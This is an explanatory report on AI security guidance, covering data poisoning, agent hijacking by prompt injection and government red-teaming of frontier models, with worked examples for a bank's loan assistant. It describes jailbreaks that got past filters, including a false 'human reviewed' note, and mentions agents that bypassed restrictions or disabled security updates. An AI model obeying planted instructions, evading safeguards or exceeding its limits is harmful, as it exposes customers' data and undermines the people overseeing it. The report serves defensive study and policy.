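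When a dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker can often buy enough of the expired domains on it to poison it for about $1,000, according to the NSA, and in one case for as little as $60. If the dataset's publisher attaches a cryptographic hash to each item, developers can defend against this simply by discarding any downloaded item that doesn't match its hash.

Attackers can also poison the snapshots of its pages that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Because the timing is known, an attacker can make false edits just before a snapshot, leaving volunteers no time to undo them. Researchers estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. The NSA suggests that Wikipedia snapshot its pages in random order, or hold edits back until someone has reviewed them.

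Data crawled from the open web is harder to defend because no publisher vouches for it and there is no original version to compare it with. Developers could check such data by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. The NSA advises organisations without the resources for such checks not to use web-crawled data for now.

The bank can't do any of this for a model that someone else has already trained. The NSA therefore recommends asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. This is a weak assurance, since a developer who never looked for poisoned data could give it honestly. Ideally, the NSA would also like developers to describe their filtering and provide test results, but it admits that filtering at this scale is still a research problem and that it can't prescribe exact methods.

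### Deployment

The NSA's 2024 guide suits the bank well because it covers organisations that run an outside developer's system on their own premises or in a private cloud. It does not cover firms whose staff use a chatbot on someone else's servers. The NSA (2024) said in its press release that it wrote the guide for owners of national security systems and for defence contractors, so some of the measures are stricter than most banks would choose.

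The NSA first recommends that whoever is accountable for an organisation's cybersecurity also be accountable for the security of its AI. Otherwise, the data scientists and the IT department may each assume that the other is watching the AI assistant.

The bank should then inspect the downloaded model in an isolated area before moving it to the ordinary network. Some file formats for model weights can carry code that runs as soon as the file loads, and the NCSC advises treating weights from outside as untrusted code. A scanner may catch such code, but not a backdoor in the weights.

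The NSA wants organisations to encrypt model weights, keep the encryption keys in a tamper-resistant device, and require two people to approve access. These measures make sense for a frontier developer, whose unreleased weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. The bank gains little from keeping its weights secret while anyone can download the same file, but it still has to stop people from altering them. Secrecy will matter once it fine-tunes the model on confidential documents.

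Before launch, outside experts should audit the system and try to break into it. The NCSC adds that providers should release a system only after a security evaluation, and should tell users about its known limitations. Failures to catch before staff start using the assistant might include a hash that no longer matches, or a tester getting the assistant to reveal a board paper.

### Operation

Once an AI system is running, the NSA advises operators to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to set up automatic alerts. Very frequent or repetitive questions may mean that someone is using a program to extract information. Operators need a quick way to block a suspicious user and, in a major incident, to cut off all incoming connections. The logs also need protection, because at the bank they would contain applicants' debts and loan officers' questions about the applicants.

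A model can also get worse without any attack, because the world stops resembling its training data. Engineers call this data drift. The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests drift, while abrupt change suggests poisoning. The rule has exceptions. One of the NSA's own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the results overnight. A backdoor may not affect ordinary performance at all until someone uses the trigger phrase. Operators can use the rule to decide what to investigate first, but they shouldn't rely on it alone to determine the cause.

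Updates need as much care as the original launch, because a new version of a model may behave differently on questions the old one handled well. The NSA recommends a full evaluation before an updated model goes live, and a way to return quickly to the last version that worked. The NCSC says suppliers should let customers try a new version in advance, and should number the versions of their programming interfaces so that a customer's system doesn't change without warning.

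### AI in industrial control systems

A wrong answer from an AI system can injure someone in a power station or a waterworks, so CISA and its partners use "safety" in its engineering sense, the prevention of physical harm. They hold that people remain responsible for safety whatever the software does, and that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments.

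CISA illustrates the principles with a fictional company that wants to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. It first has to ask whether an established, simpler tool would work. If it chooses AI, it needs a system that rarely raises false alarms. Suppose the system checks the generator daily and wrongly predicts a failure on 1% of days, while the generator fails once in ten years. Its operators would see about 36 false alarms for each real failure, and might well start ignoring them.

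CISA prefers that the plant push data out to the AI system, with no permanent connection back in. An attacker who takes over the AI system could corrupt its advice but couldn't use it as a standing route to the generator's controls. Where AI does control equipment directly, CISA wants a person in the loop and a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation whenever the outputs leave a safe range.

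That fallback works only if the staff can still run the plant by hand. Operators should keep practising manual control and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they can hear. Vendors should disclose where their products contain AI, let operators turn it off, and warn customers if they discover it can give improper advice.

### The UK Code and the ETSI standard

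The joint guides make it hard to tell which measures are the minimum and which are merely good practice. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) separates the two by using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The whole Code is voluntary, so an organisation has to meet the requirements only if it wants to say that it follows the Code.

The government consulted on a draft between May and August 2024, and 80% of respondents supported the plan for a code and an international standard. As the UK government explained in its response, it then added a principle on retiring a system and a new role, the data custodian. The final version has 13 principles in five phases:

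- **Design:** train staff about threats to AI; design for security; assess threats and manage risks; make human responsibility possible.
- **Development:** protect assets; secure infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test.
- **Deployment:** communicate with users and others affected.
- **Maintenance:** supply security updates; monitor behaviour.
- **End of life:** dispose of data and models properly.

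Most of the duties fall on three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators run it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control who may use the data and keep it accurate. One organisation can hold several roles. The bank holds all three because it built the assistant, runs it and controls the documents.

The division is most useful when a problem has no fix. If a developer finds a threat that it can't resolve, it shall tell the system operator, who shall tell the users. If the threat is hidden instructions in documents, the model's developer has to warn the bank, and the bank has to warn its loan officers. The developer also tests before release, and the operator tests again before deployment with the developer's help.

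The government took the Code to ETSI, a European standards organisation, which published it as technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025. According to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, a revised version became a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025 after national standards bodies voted for it. Those bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard. Adoption doesn't make it law. Estonia had adopted it by the end of 2025, and the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation.

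The standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), follows the British text closely. Of its 72 provisions, 49 contain "shall", which marks a requirement, and 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation. All six provisions on the supply chain contain "shall", but only one of the five on human responsibility does. The standard requires operators to keep logs and developers to test their systems for security, but it only recommends that operators analyse those logs and that developers use independent testers.

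Some of the requirements are also too broad to mean much. One requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which nobody can currently promise for a language model that reads documents from unknown sources. Another requires operators to choose controls in line with their "corporate risk tolerance", which gives them much the same discretion as NIST's framework does.

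### Protecting training data in American and British wording

Training data protection is a good test of how far an outsider could check these texts, because the NSA and the UK government both cover it at length.

| Aim | NSA, May 2025 | UK Code, January 2025 | What an auditor with access could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep intruders out | Control access, encrypt data, and use storage that meets a named federal standard | Shall protect sensitive data against unauthorised access | Access lists, encryption settings, the storage product's certificate |
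| Notice changes | Hash datasets; sign originals and every revision | Shall have tools to track, authenticate and manage versions | Whether a fresh hash matches the recorded one |
| Know the origin | Track the data's path in a signed record that nobody can quietly edit | Shall document the source and use of public data; should record the web address and date | A random sample of items traced to their source |

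The American text specifies methods in more detail, down to the type of encryption, but its "best practices" are optional. The British text states duties more firmly but is vaguer about how to meet them. For example, developers shall provide "proportionate" protection for confidential training data, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same server complies. They would be more likely to agree on whether an item in the dataset has a recorded address and date, but the Code only recommends recording those.

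The contrast has more to do with the type of document than with the country that produced it. The NCSC signed the NSA's guide, so British officials have endorsed both approaches. A customer can combine them in a contract, using the Code to define the supplier's obligations and the NSA's guide to specify how to meet them. ETSI has also published TS 104 216, a companion document on assessing whether a system conforms to the standard.

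The Code requires developers to release hashes for any model components they share, so that recipients can confirm the components are authentic. Developers must also publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. They can keep the training data and the records about it inside the company, so an auditor needs the company's permission to see them. The Code recommends that developers share their documentation with system operators but doesn't require them to make it public.

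## Securing AI agents

So far the bank's assistant can only answer questions. If the bank also lets it email applicants, update loan files and order credit reports, it becomes an AI agent. The instruction an applicant hid in a bank statement, which could already falsify a summary, could then cause the agent to send the applicant another customer's records from the bank's own email account.

In agent hijacking, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent carries them out. This is indirect prompt injection with higher stakes, because the agent can use credentials such as passwords and access keys. If the agent is already logged in to an account, the attacker can act through it without stealing the password.

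An AI agent can become what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent with access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted account taking permitted actions, which delays detection.

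### The first government tests

The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, published an early set of hijacking tests in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that the institute's staff used AgentDojo, an open-source test from the university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across an attacker's instructions while doing it. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

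The institute tested agents built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting these attacks. It also added more dangerous scenarios, in which the attacker tried to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with each kind of request.

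The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Staff from the institute and UK AISI then red-teamed the model, attacking it to find its weaknesses. They used some of the workspace tasks to write new attacks specifically for this model, then tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about an agent's surroundings.

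These percentages are out of date because developers have since replaced the model several times. The jump from 11% to 81% still matters, since the model stayed the same and only the attack changed. A customer who had seen only the first figure would have badly underestimated the risk. Anyone can run the extended test, which is available as *AgentDojo* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations.

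### What repeated attempts add

An attacker can often try many times, because they lose almost nothing when an email fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 10% chance per attempt, 25 attempts give 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

Real results don't follow the formula exactly. The institute tested five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a multi-step extortion scheme, and found an average success rate of 57% on one attempt. After 25 attempts the average was 80%, whereas the formula gives almost 100%. One reason is that an average hides differences between tasks. If four tasks eventually succeeded and the fifth never did, the average would never exceed 80%, however often the attacker tried. Another reason is that repeated attempts are similar. If a model identifies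 a particular text as an attack once, it will probably do so again.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives figures that show the same pattern in newer models. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rate within 15 would be about 38%. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%, and the rate within 15 would be roughly 3% if the attempts were independent.

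Attempts can also become more likely to succeed as an attack continues, because people and AI systems learn from their failures. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a group of AI agents searched for attacks and revised them after each failure. The attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 26%.

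### Newer results

The largest recent evidence involving both institutes comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. UK AISI sponsored it and helped design the scenarios. CAISI contributed to the analysis and receives the competition's data (CAISI, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*). The institutes had also worked together on an earlier contest, which Gray Swan (2025) said they would judge jointly. Entrants in that contest made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

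The newer competition tested only instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. In most scenarios, entrants also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models weren't reliably safer. CAISI had separately found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones.

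Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants still hijacked it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so there was little sign that participants were running out of ideas. If the bank received ten malicious documents a week and each had a 0.5% chance of working, it could expect a hijacking about every 20 weeks.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, since entrants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A criminal would usually have to guess both. But some attacks needed only small changes to work on different models and tasks, and one family succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

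Gray Swan has repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026, and the newest models do much better. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks collected from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But those attacks were written for other models, so this result is closer to the institute's 11% figure than to its 81% figure.

Two studies from November 2026 show how much security results depend on the type of test. In Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues' *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection tried one fixed attack on its own model and ten others. The attack never worked on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in 949 attempts based on the AgentDojo benchmark. Kimi K3 resisted the adaptive attackers in Kurakin and colleagues' study in only 1 of 100 scenarios.

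The comparison isn't exact, because Kurakin and colleagues gave the attackers harmless goals, such as logging someone's blood pressure, and a model might be less likely to follow a request that looks dangerous. They chose such goals to test whether a model follows instructions in data, separately from whether it recognises a threat. They also point out that an attacker can build a harmful act from innocent-looking steps. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine, but together they amount to ransomware.

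The study also tested the Gemini models without the filters and other defences that normally protect them. When the researchers attacked an older Gemini model with those defences on, using a different attacker and allowing 25 attempts, they succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. The defences may therefore help considerably, but they don't stop every attack.

Simple measures can help too. Reflection added a short instruction telling each model to treat whatever its tools return as data, which cut the fixed attack's success rate on one model from 43.4% to 1.1%. Reflection cautions that this result doesn't apply to attackers who adapt to the instruction. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, allowed up to 200 attempts per scenario, seldom succeeded on any one attempt against Reflection's model. But across hijacking and three other kinds of attack, it succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

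### What the six agencies advise

CISA (2026) and five partners released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The partners are the NSA, the UK NCSC and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), told clients to expect growing pressure to comply with rules on agents and to keep records of how they reduce the risks. The guidance itself is voluntary. It sorts the risks into five categories:

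- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings.
- Design and configuration: the set-up is weak, for example because the system checks an agent's permissions only when it starts.
- Behaviour: an agent does something harmful or unexpected, whether because of an attacker or because it takes a shortcut, such as turning off security updates to keep a server running.
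- Structure: agents and tools depend on one another, so a false output from one can mislead the rest.
- Accountability: nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome.

The bank's problem involves most of these. Hijacking falls under behaviour, but excessive privileges make it worse, and poor records make it harder to investigate.

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register of trusted agents. The system should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the register. If ten agents share one permanent key, a thief who copies it can pose as any of them, and the operator can't block the thief without stopping all ten. With separate keys, the operator can block one agent and trace what it did. Identity checks won't stop a hijacked agent, though, because it still presents its own valid keys.

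Least privilege becomes more important with AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to apply it task by task, with credentials that expire when the task ends. The system should check permission again at each request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. They should run where they can't alter the logs, so that a hijacked agent can't erase the evidence.

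The people who design or run the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies want a person to approve actions that could do great damage or are hard to undo, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. Any request to delete logs should also require a person's approval.

Approval works only if the person sees what the agent is about to do. In the competition, hijacked agents carried out the attacker's task and then gave the user a normal-looking reply. A loan officer who reads only the agent's description, "send the applicant a reminder", may approve an email with somebody else's bank statement attached. The approval screen should therefore show the recipient, text and attachments taken directly from the email. Even then, an officer who has to approve 200 emails a day will probably stop reading them.

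The agencies say that checking and filtering inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks. Until standards and testing methods mature, they want organisations to put containment and the ability to reverse an agent's actions ahead of efficiency. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the bank's agent, since loan files are sensitive. Yet the agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and much of their advice would be unnecessary if every organisation kept to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

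The guidance recommends more than a hundred practices and doesn't rank them. Least privilege appears alongside much more demanding measures, such as a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged action. A large bank may be able to implement most of them, but a small firm that buys an agent as a subscription has to guess which few matter most, and may have no way to configure some of them.

### Work still in progress

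NIST and CAISI have started three projects on agents, but none has produced requirements yet. In January 2026, CAISI published a request for information in the Federal Register to gather evidence for later guidance. It asked companies and researchers what threats agents face, which defences work and how to measure an agent's security.

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative the following month. NIST wants agents that people can adopt with confidence, that act securely for their users and that can work with one another. The initiative supports standards written mainly by industry, along with open protocols and research on security and identity. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026), from the think tank America First Policy Institute, supports stronger security largely as a way to increase the use of agents. It argues that the government could speed up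 adoption by promoting strong security standards and publishing clear guidance on deployment.

Also in February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The paper proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. One such standard is OAuth, which lets an app act for a user with limited permissions, such as reading a calendar, without learning the user's password.

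Authorisation is harder for an agent than for an ordinary app, because nobody can list in advance everything the agent will do. If the bank's agent works under its own powerful account, it can expose restricted files to junior staff, as the assistant's search program could. If it works with the user's rights and that user is a senior loan officer, a hijacker can do everything the officer can, including actions unrelated to the current task. The bank probably needs to limit the agent to actions that both the officer's role and the task allow. It also needs to record who asked for each action.

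The control overlays for single agents and groups of agents are unfinished too. For now, an organisation that wants government advice specific to agents has to rely mainly on the May guidance.

### Setting a minimum without a reliable defence

A minimum requirement normally describes something a competent organisation can achieve. A rule that agents must resist hijacking would go beyond that, as the ETSI standard's requirement to withstand attacks already does. A maximum success rate for attacks, such as 1%, would be easier to test but would soon go out of date. In Kurakin and colleagues' study, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 attempts when the attackers were weaker Gemini models, but its score fell to 87% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself. A model could therefore pass such a test and, without changing, fail it months later because stronger attacking models had become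 available.

Schneier thinks prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, though he thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A different kind of model that kept instructions and data apart might make general prevention possible. Until somebody builds one that works well, the best defence is to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Dziemian et al. and Kurakin et al. both call for defences around the model as well as better training.

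For the bank, this means assuming that an applicant has taken full control of the agent and asking what happens next:

| Power the bank gives the agent | What a hijacker could do with it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read loan files | Collect other customers' records | Open only the current applicant's file |
| Send email | Send records to an outsider | Write only to the address the bank has already verified for that applicant |
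| Update loan files | Record a false income | Save changes as drafts, which a loan officer checks against the original documents |
| Order credit reports | Pry into strangers' finances or run up charges | Order only for the current applicant, with a daily cap |

With these limits, an applicant who hijacked the agent could get it to email him little beyond the contents of his own file. Ordinary software has to enforce them, because the hidden text can override a line like "email only the applicant" in the agent's instructions. An assessor can check the limits by trying to open a second applicant's file from the agent's account, which should fail whatever the model does. The result doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, so it holds until the software or permissions change.

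Containment does not prevent all harm. In one competition scenario, the attacker got an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Least privilege would not have prevented this, because an assistant that sorts email has to be able to do both. At the bank, a tired loan officer might confirm a false draft. The model's own resistance to attack, and tests of that resistance, still matter when an agent can do damage through actions its job requires. Limits can also fail without an attacker, because agents have sometimes bypassed restrictions to finish a task.

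Limits also make an agent less useful. An agent that can open only one file can't compare an application with a thousand earlier ones, which may be why the bank wanted it. The six agencies would prefer that the bank give up that efficiency, but they can't require it to.

The software developer Simon Willison has proposed a simpler test than their long list: don't use an agent anywhere that a hijacking could do irreversible damage. He still gave this advice in June 2026, after some 6,000 attempts to break into one system had failed, although he agreed that training had made these attacks much harder (Willison, 2026). If those attempts were typical of all attacks, they would suggest a success rate below about 0.05%, but that estimate doesn't cover more sophisticated attackers. The bank could adopt Willison's test as its minimum today. It can restore an altered loan file from an earlier version,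 but it can't recall an email sent outside the bank, so it would have to limit the agent's use of email first.

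## Having a frontier model tested by government evaluators

The bank can limit what its assistant does and test those limits itself, but it can't easily find out whether the underlying model would help a terrorist make a chemical weapon or a criminal gang break into a hospital's computers. Developers of frontier models test for such dangers before release, but they have a commercial interest in the result and may not know what intelligence agencies know about weapons. UK AISI and CAISI therefore run their own tests.

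In a typical test, the developer voluntarily gives the evaluators access to the model. The evaluators measure what it can do, try to break its safeguards and report to the developer, who may fix a flaw and ask them to try again. Evaluators call testing before release pre-deployment testing, though both institutes also test models already on sale.

### The agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release. MeriTalk reported in May 2026 that the institute's successor, CAISI, had renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month.

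The agreements cover joint research and the evaluation of models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, though NIST did not say which terms had changed. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

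UK AISI has similar voluntary arrangements with leading developers. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed that their institutes would work together, and late that year the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. That total isn't comparable with CAISI's, which is a count of evaluations rather than models.

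A company that signs an agreement gets free advice from specialists but no certificate. Some of the specialists can draw on classified information. In the United States, the company also gets a main government contact for testing and research.

### What a developer should do beforehand

Government testers have far less time with a model than the people who built it, so most of the testing falls to the developer. The main American guide to this work is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. It's a voluntary guide in its second draft, on which NIST took comments until March 2025, as NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced. It has seven objectives for developers:

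1. identify how people might misuse the model;
2. plan how to manage that risk;
3. protect the model from theft, if necessary;
4. measure the risk;
5. reduce it before release;
6. watch for misuse and respond to it;
7. disclose how the company manages the risk.

The work starts before training, when the developer uses similar models already on the market as a guide to forecast what the new model will be able to do. The developer also writes "threat profiles", which describe who might misuse the model, which steps they would have to complete, where the model would help and what harm could follow. For example, a profile might describe a small extortion gang that can write phishing emails but can't find new flaws in software. If the planned model can find such flaws, the gang could move from stealing passwords to shutting down hospitals.

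The developer should then assess the marginal risk, which is how much the model adds to what the gang could already do with other tools, including existing AI models. This comparison is fair to developers, who shouldn't have to answer for information that is in any library. But it also lets each developer argue that its model is only slightly more dangerous than its rivals' models. If they all do so, these small increases can add up to a large increase in the total danger.

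Theft matters because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends limiting who inside the company can reach the weights, requiring two people to act together, and blocking attempts to copy very large files out of the network. It also says developers should consider hiring people to try to break in. Its strictest advice is for companies whose safety plans depend on keeping a model confidential. They should develop the model only once they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and if the risk rises, they should adjust or halt development until it is under control. The objective includes "if necessary" because only some models pose enough risk of misuse to need this much protection.

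Before release, the developer tests the model's abilities and safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The institute suggests leaving a "margin of safety", because attackers will keep learning after testing ends. If the developer can't manage the risk, it should consider a delay, more safeguards or a more limited release. As with NIST's other frameworks, though, the developer judges the risk against its own tolerance. It may also replace any of the suggested practices with an alternative.

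UK AISI covers safeguards against misuse in more detail. In February 2025 it published principles for evaluating them in five steps. A developer states what its safeguards have to achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are enough.

It is important that a developer sets its requirement before it collects results, because otherwise it can pick a requirement to match them. If it writes at the start that a novice with a week to spare must not be able to get usable instructions for making a nerve agent, its own tests can show that it has failed to meet that requirement. UK AISI leaves the choice of requirement to the developer, so two companies could follow all five steps and protect the public to very different degrees.

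### What the testers receive

The public uses a frontier model with its safeguards switched on. If a tester asks this version how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns about the safeguards but not whether the model could give correct instructions without them.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Testing these versions shows what someone could get from the model after stealing the weights or finding a reliable jailbreak. Testers also need the protected version to learn how hard a jailbreak is to find. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product.

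Evaluators can use more than the model. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described what they had given the two institutes. Anthropic's list included prototypes of its safeguards, internal documentation, and the scores that its filters assigned to the testers' messages. Those scores show a tester whether a failed attack came close to succeeding, which an ordinary attacker has to guess. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger, and turned off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately.

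Testers also need the company's permission, because its terms of service usually forbid the questions they have to ask, and its systems may close their accounts for asking. The American draft recommends that developers consider waiving those terms and any legal liability for people who test the safeguards.

Some questions are too sensitive to send to a company's servers. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other parts of government can take part through its TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. A weapons specialist could then check whether a model's answer reveals a secret without disclosing that secret to the developer.

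### Testing for dangerous abilities

Testers usually start with tests that take few resources. If a model fails an easy automated test of the skills an attacker would need, it probably lacks more advanced ones. If it passes, or the result is unclear, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises a more precise test that takes more resources. A good score on the first test doesn't prove the model is dangerous, because making a weapon takes a long series of steps, many of which depend on equipment, materials and practice that a model can't supply.

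Cyber tests are the easiest to automate because a computer can check the result. In a "capture the flag" exercise, evaluators hide a short string of text on a vulnerable server, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Evaluators can chain such steps together in a cyber range.

Biology is harder to test this way. Evaluators can ask a model why a laboratory procedure failed, or give it biologists' software and see whether it can design a DNA sequence. But a model that answers every question correctly may still be little help to a beginner whose hands shake or whose samples are contaminated.

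Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released a chemistry test called DualChem in October 2026 after developing it with CAISSI under a joint research agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions, chosen by experts, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Few are obviously malicious. The same procedure can make a useful material or a harmful one, and the model can't determine which the questioner intends.

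Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half correctly, while the best answered about two-thirds correctly. The models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. Refusals that don't depend on the risk inconvenience legitimate users without protecting anyone. Refusing every doubtful question would also be a poor solution, since most people who ask about chemical synthesis are presumably chemists or students.

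### Measuring how much a model helps a person

DualChem is meant to assess how much a model could help a novice, but it scores only the model's answers. A novice may misunderstand a correct answer or fail to spot a wrong one, so researchers need human participants to measure this uplift directly.

In a human uplift study, one group attempts a task with AI and another attempts it without, with participants typically assigned at random (Signature Science, 2026, describing a study led by RAND). Uplift is the difference between the groups' results. Suppose 12 of 40 novices complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help, and 6 of 40 complete it with only an internet search. The success rates are 30% and 15%, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points, so the model may have doubled the novices' chances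 or made no difference.

Larger groups would help, but they cost more and don't solve every problem. The evaluation group METR had several of the remaining problems in a study of programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those people gain the most from AI, a study without them will understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time people who had several AI agents working at once.

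A study of weapons or hacking could have the same difficulties, and its researchers can't recruit real terrorists. Students or paid novices may be less patient or more skilled than someone with a cause. The comparison group is also becoming harder to define, because an ordinary internet search now often returns an answer written by AI.

CAISSI's November 2026 draft, NIST SP 2400-801, is its first set of guidelines devoted to uplift studies. Until it's final, anyone reading a claim about uplift should ask what the comparison group was allowed to use, how many people took part, and how many dropped out.

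### Attacking the safeguards

Once evaluators know what a model can do, they try to get the version with safeguards to do it. UK AISI's testers look especially for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. These are more dangerous than a jailbreak that gets one answer about one chemical, because an attacker can keep asking follow-up questions throughout a project.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants the red team to have a clear goal, a measure of success and a reason to try hard. The team should be independent of the developer and know at least as much about the system as a real attacker would. Testers often can't attempt the real crime, so they use a substitute, which should be at least as easy. If the substitute is harder, a failed attack proves very little, because criminals might still manage the real crime.

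Time is the hardest resource for testers to match. A few testers may work on a model for two weeks, while thousands of people will attack it for as long as it is available. The American draft recommends comparing the testers' skill, resources and time with the attackers', then making the testers' job easier to offset any disadvantage. For example, a developer could tell them how the filters work or let them attack one layer of defense at a time. If a gap remains, the developer should allow for it when interpreting the results. A report that nobody found a universal jailbreak is incomplete unless it states how many people tried, for how long and with what help.

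### Reports, repairs and retests

In July 2025, CAISI's staff tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could browse the web and use a computer on a customer's behalf. They had seen an early version, which helped them understand how it worked, and they kept testing after its release. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. The team then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack and got past those protections about half the time.

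An attacker who did the same could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the customer on any website they had logged in to. CAISI reported this to OpenAI, which said it fixed the flaws within one business day. A conventional security test or a test of the model alone would probably have missed the attack, because it relied on weaknesses in both the software and the model.

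Testers from the two institutes found a different problem in Anthropic's filters, which guard Claude against requests about biological and chemical weapons. They could get past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the exchange, a flaw Anthropic then patched. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations so that the filters didn't detect them. Blocking that one disguise would have left others, so Anthropic redesigned the system to address the whole class of attacks.

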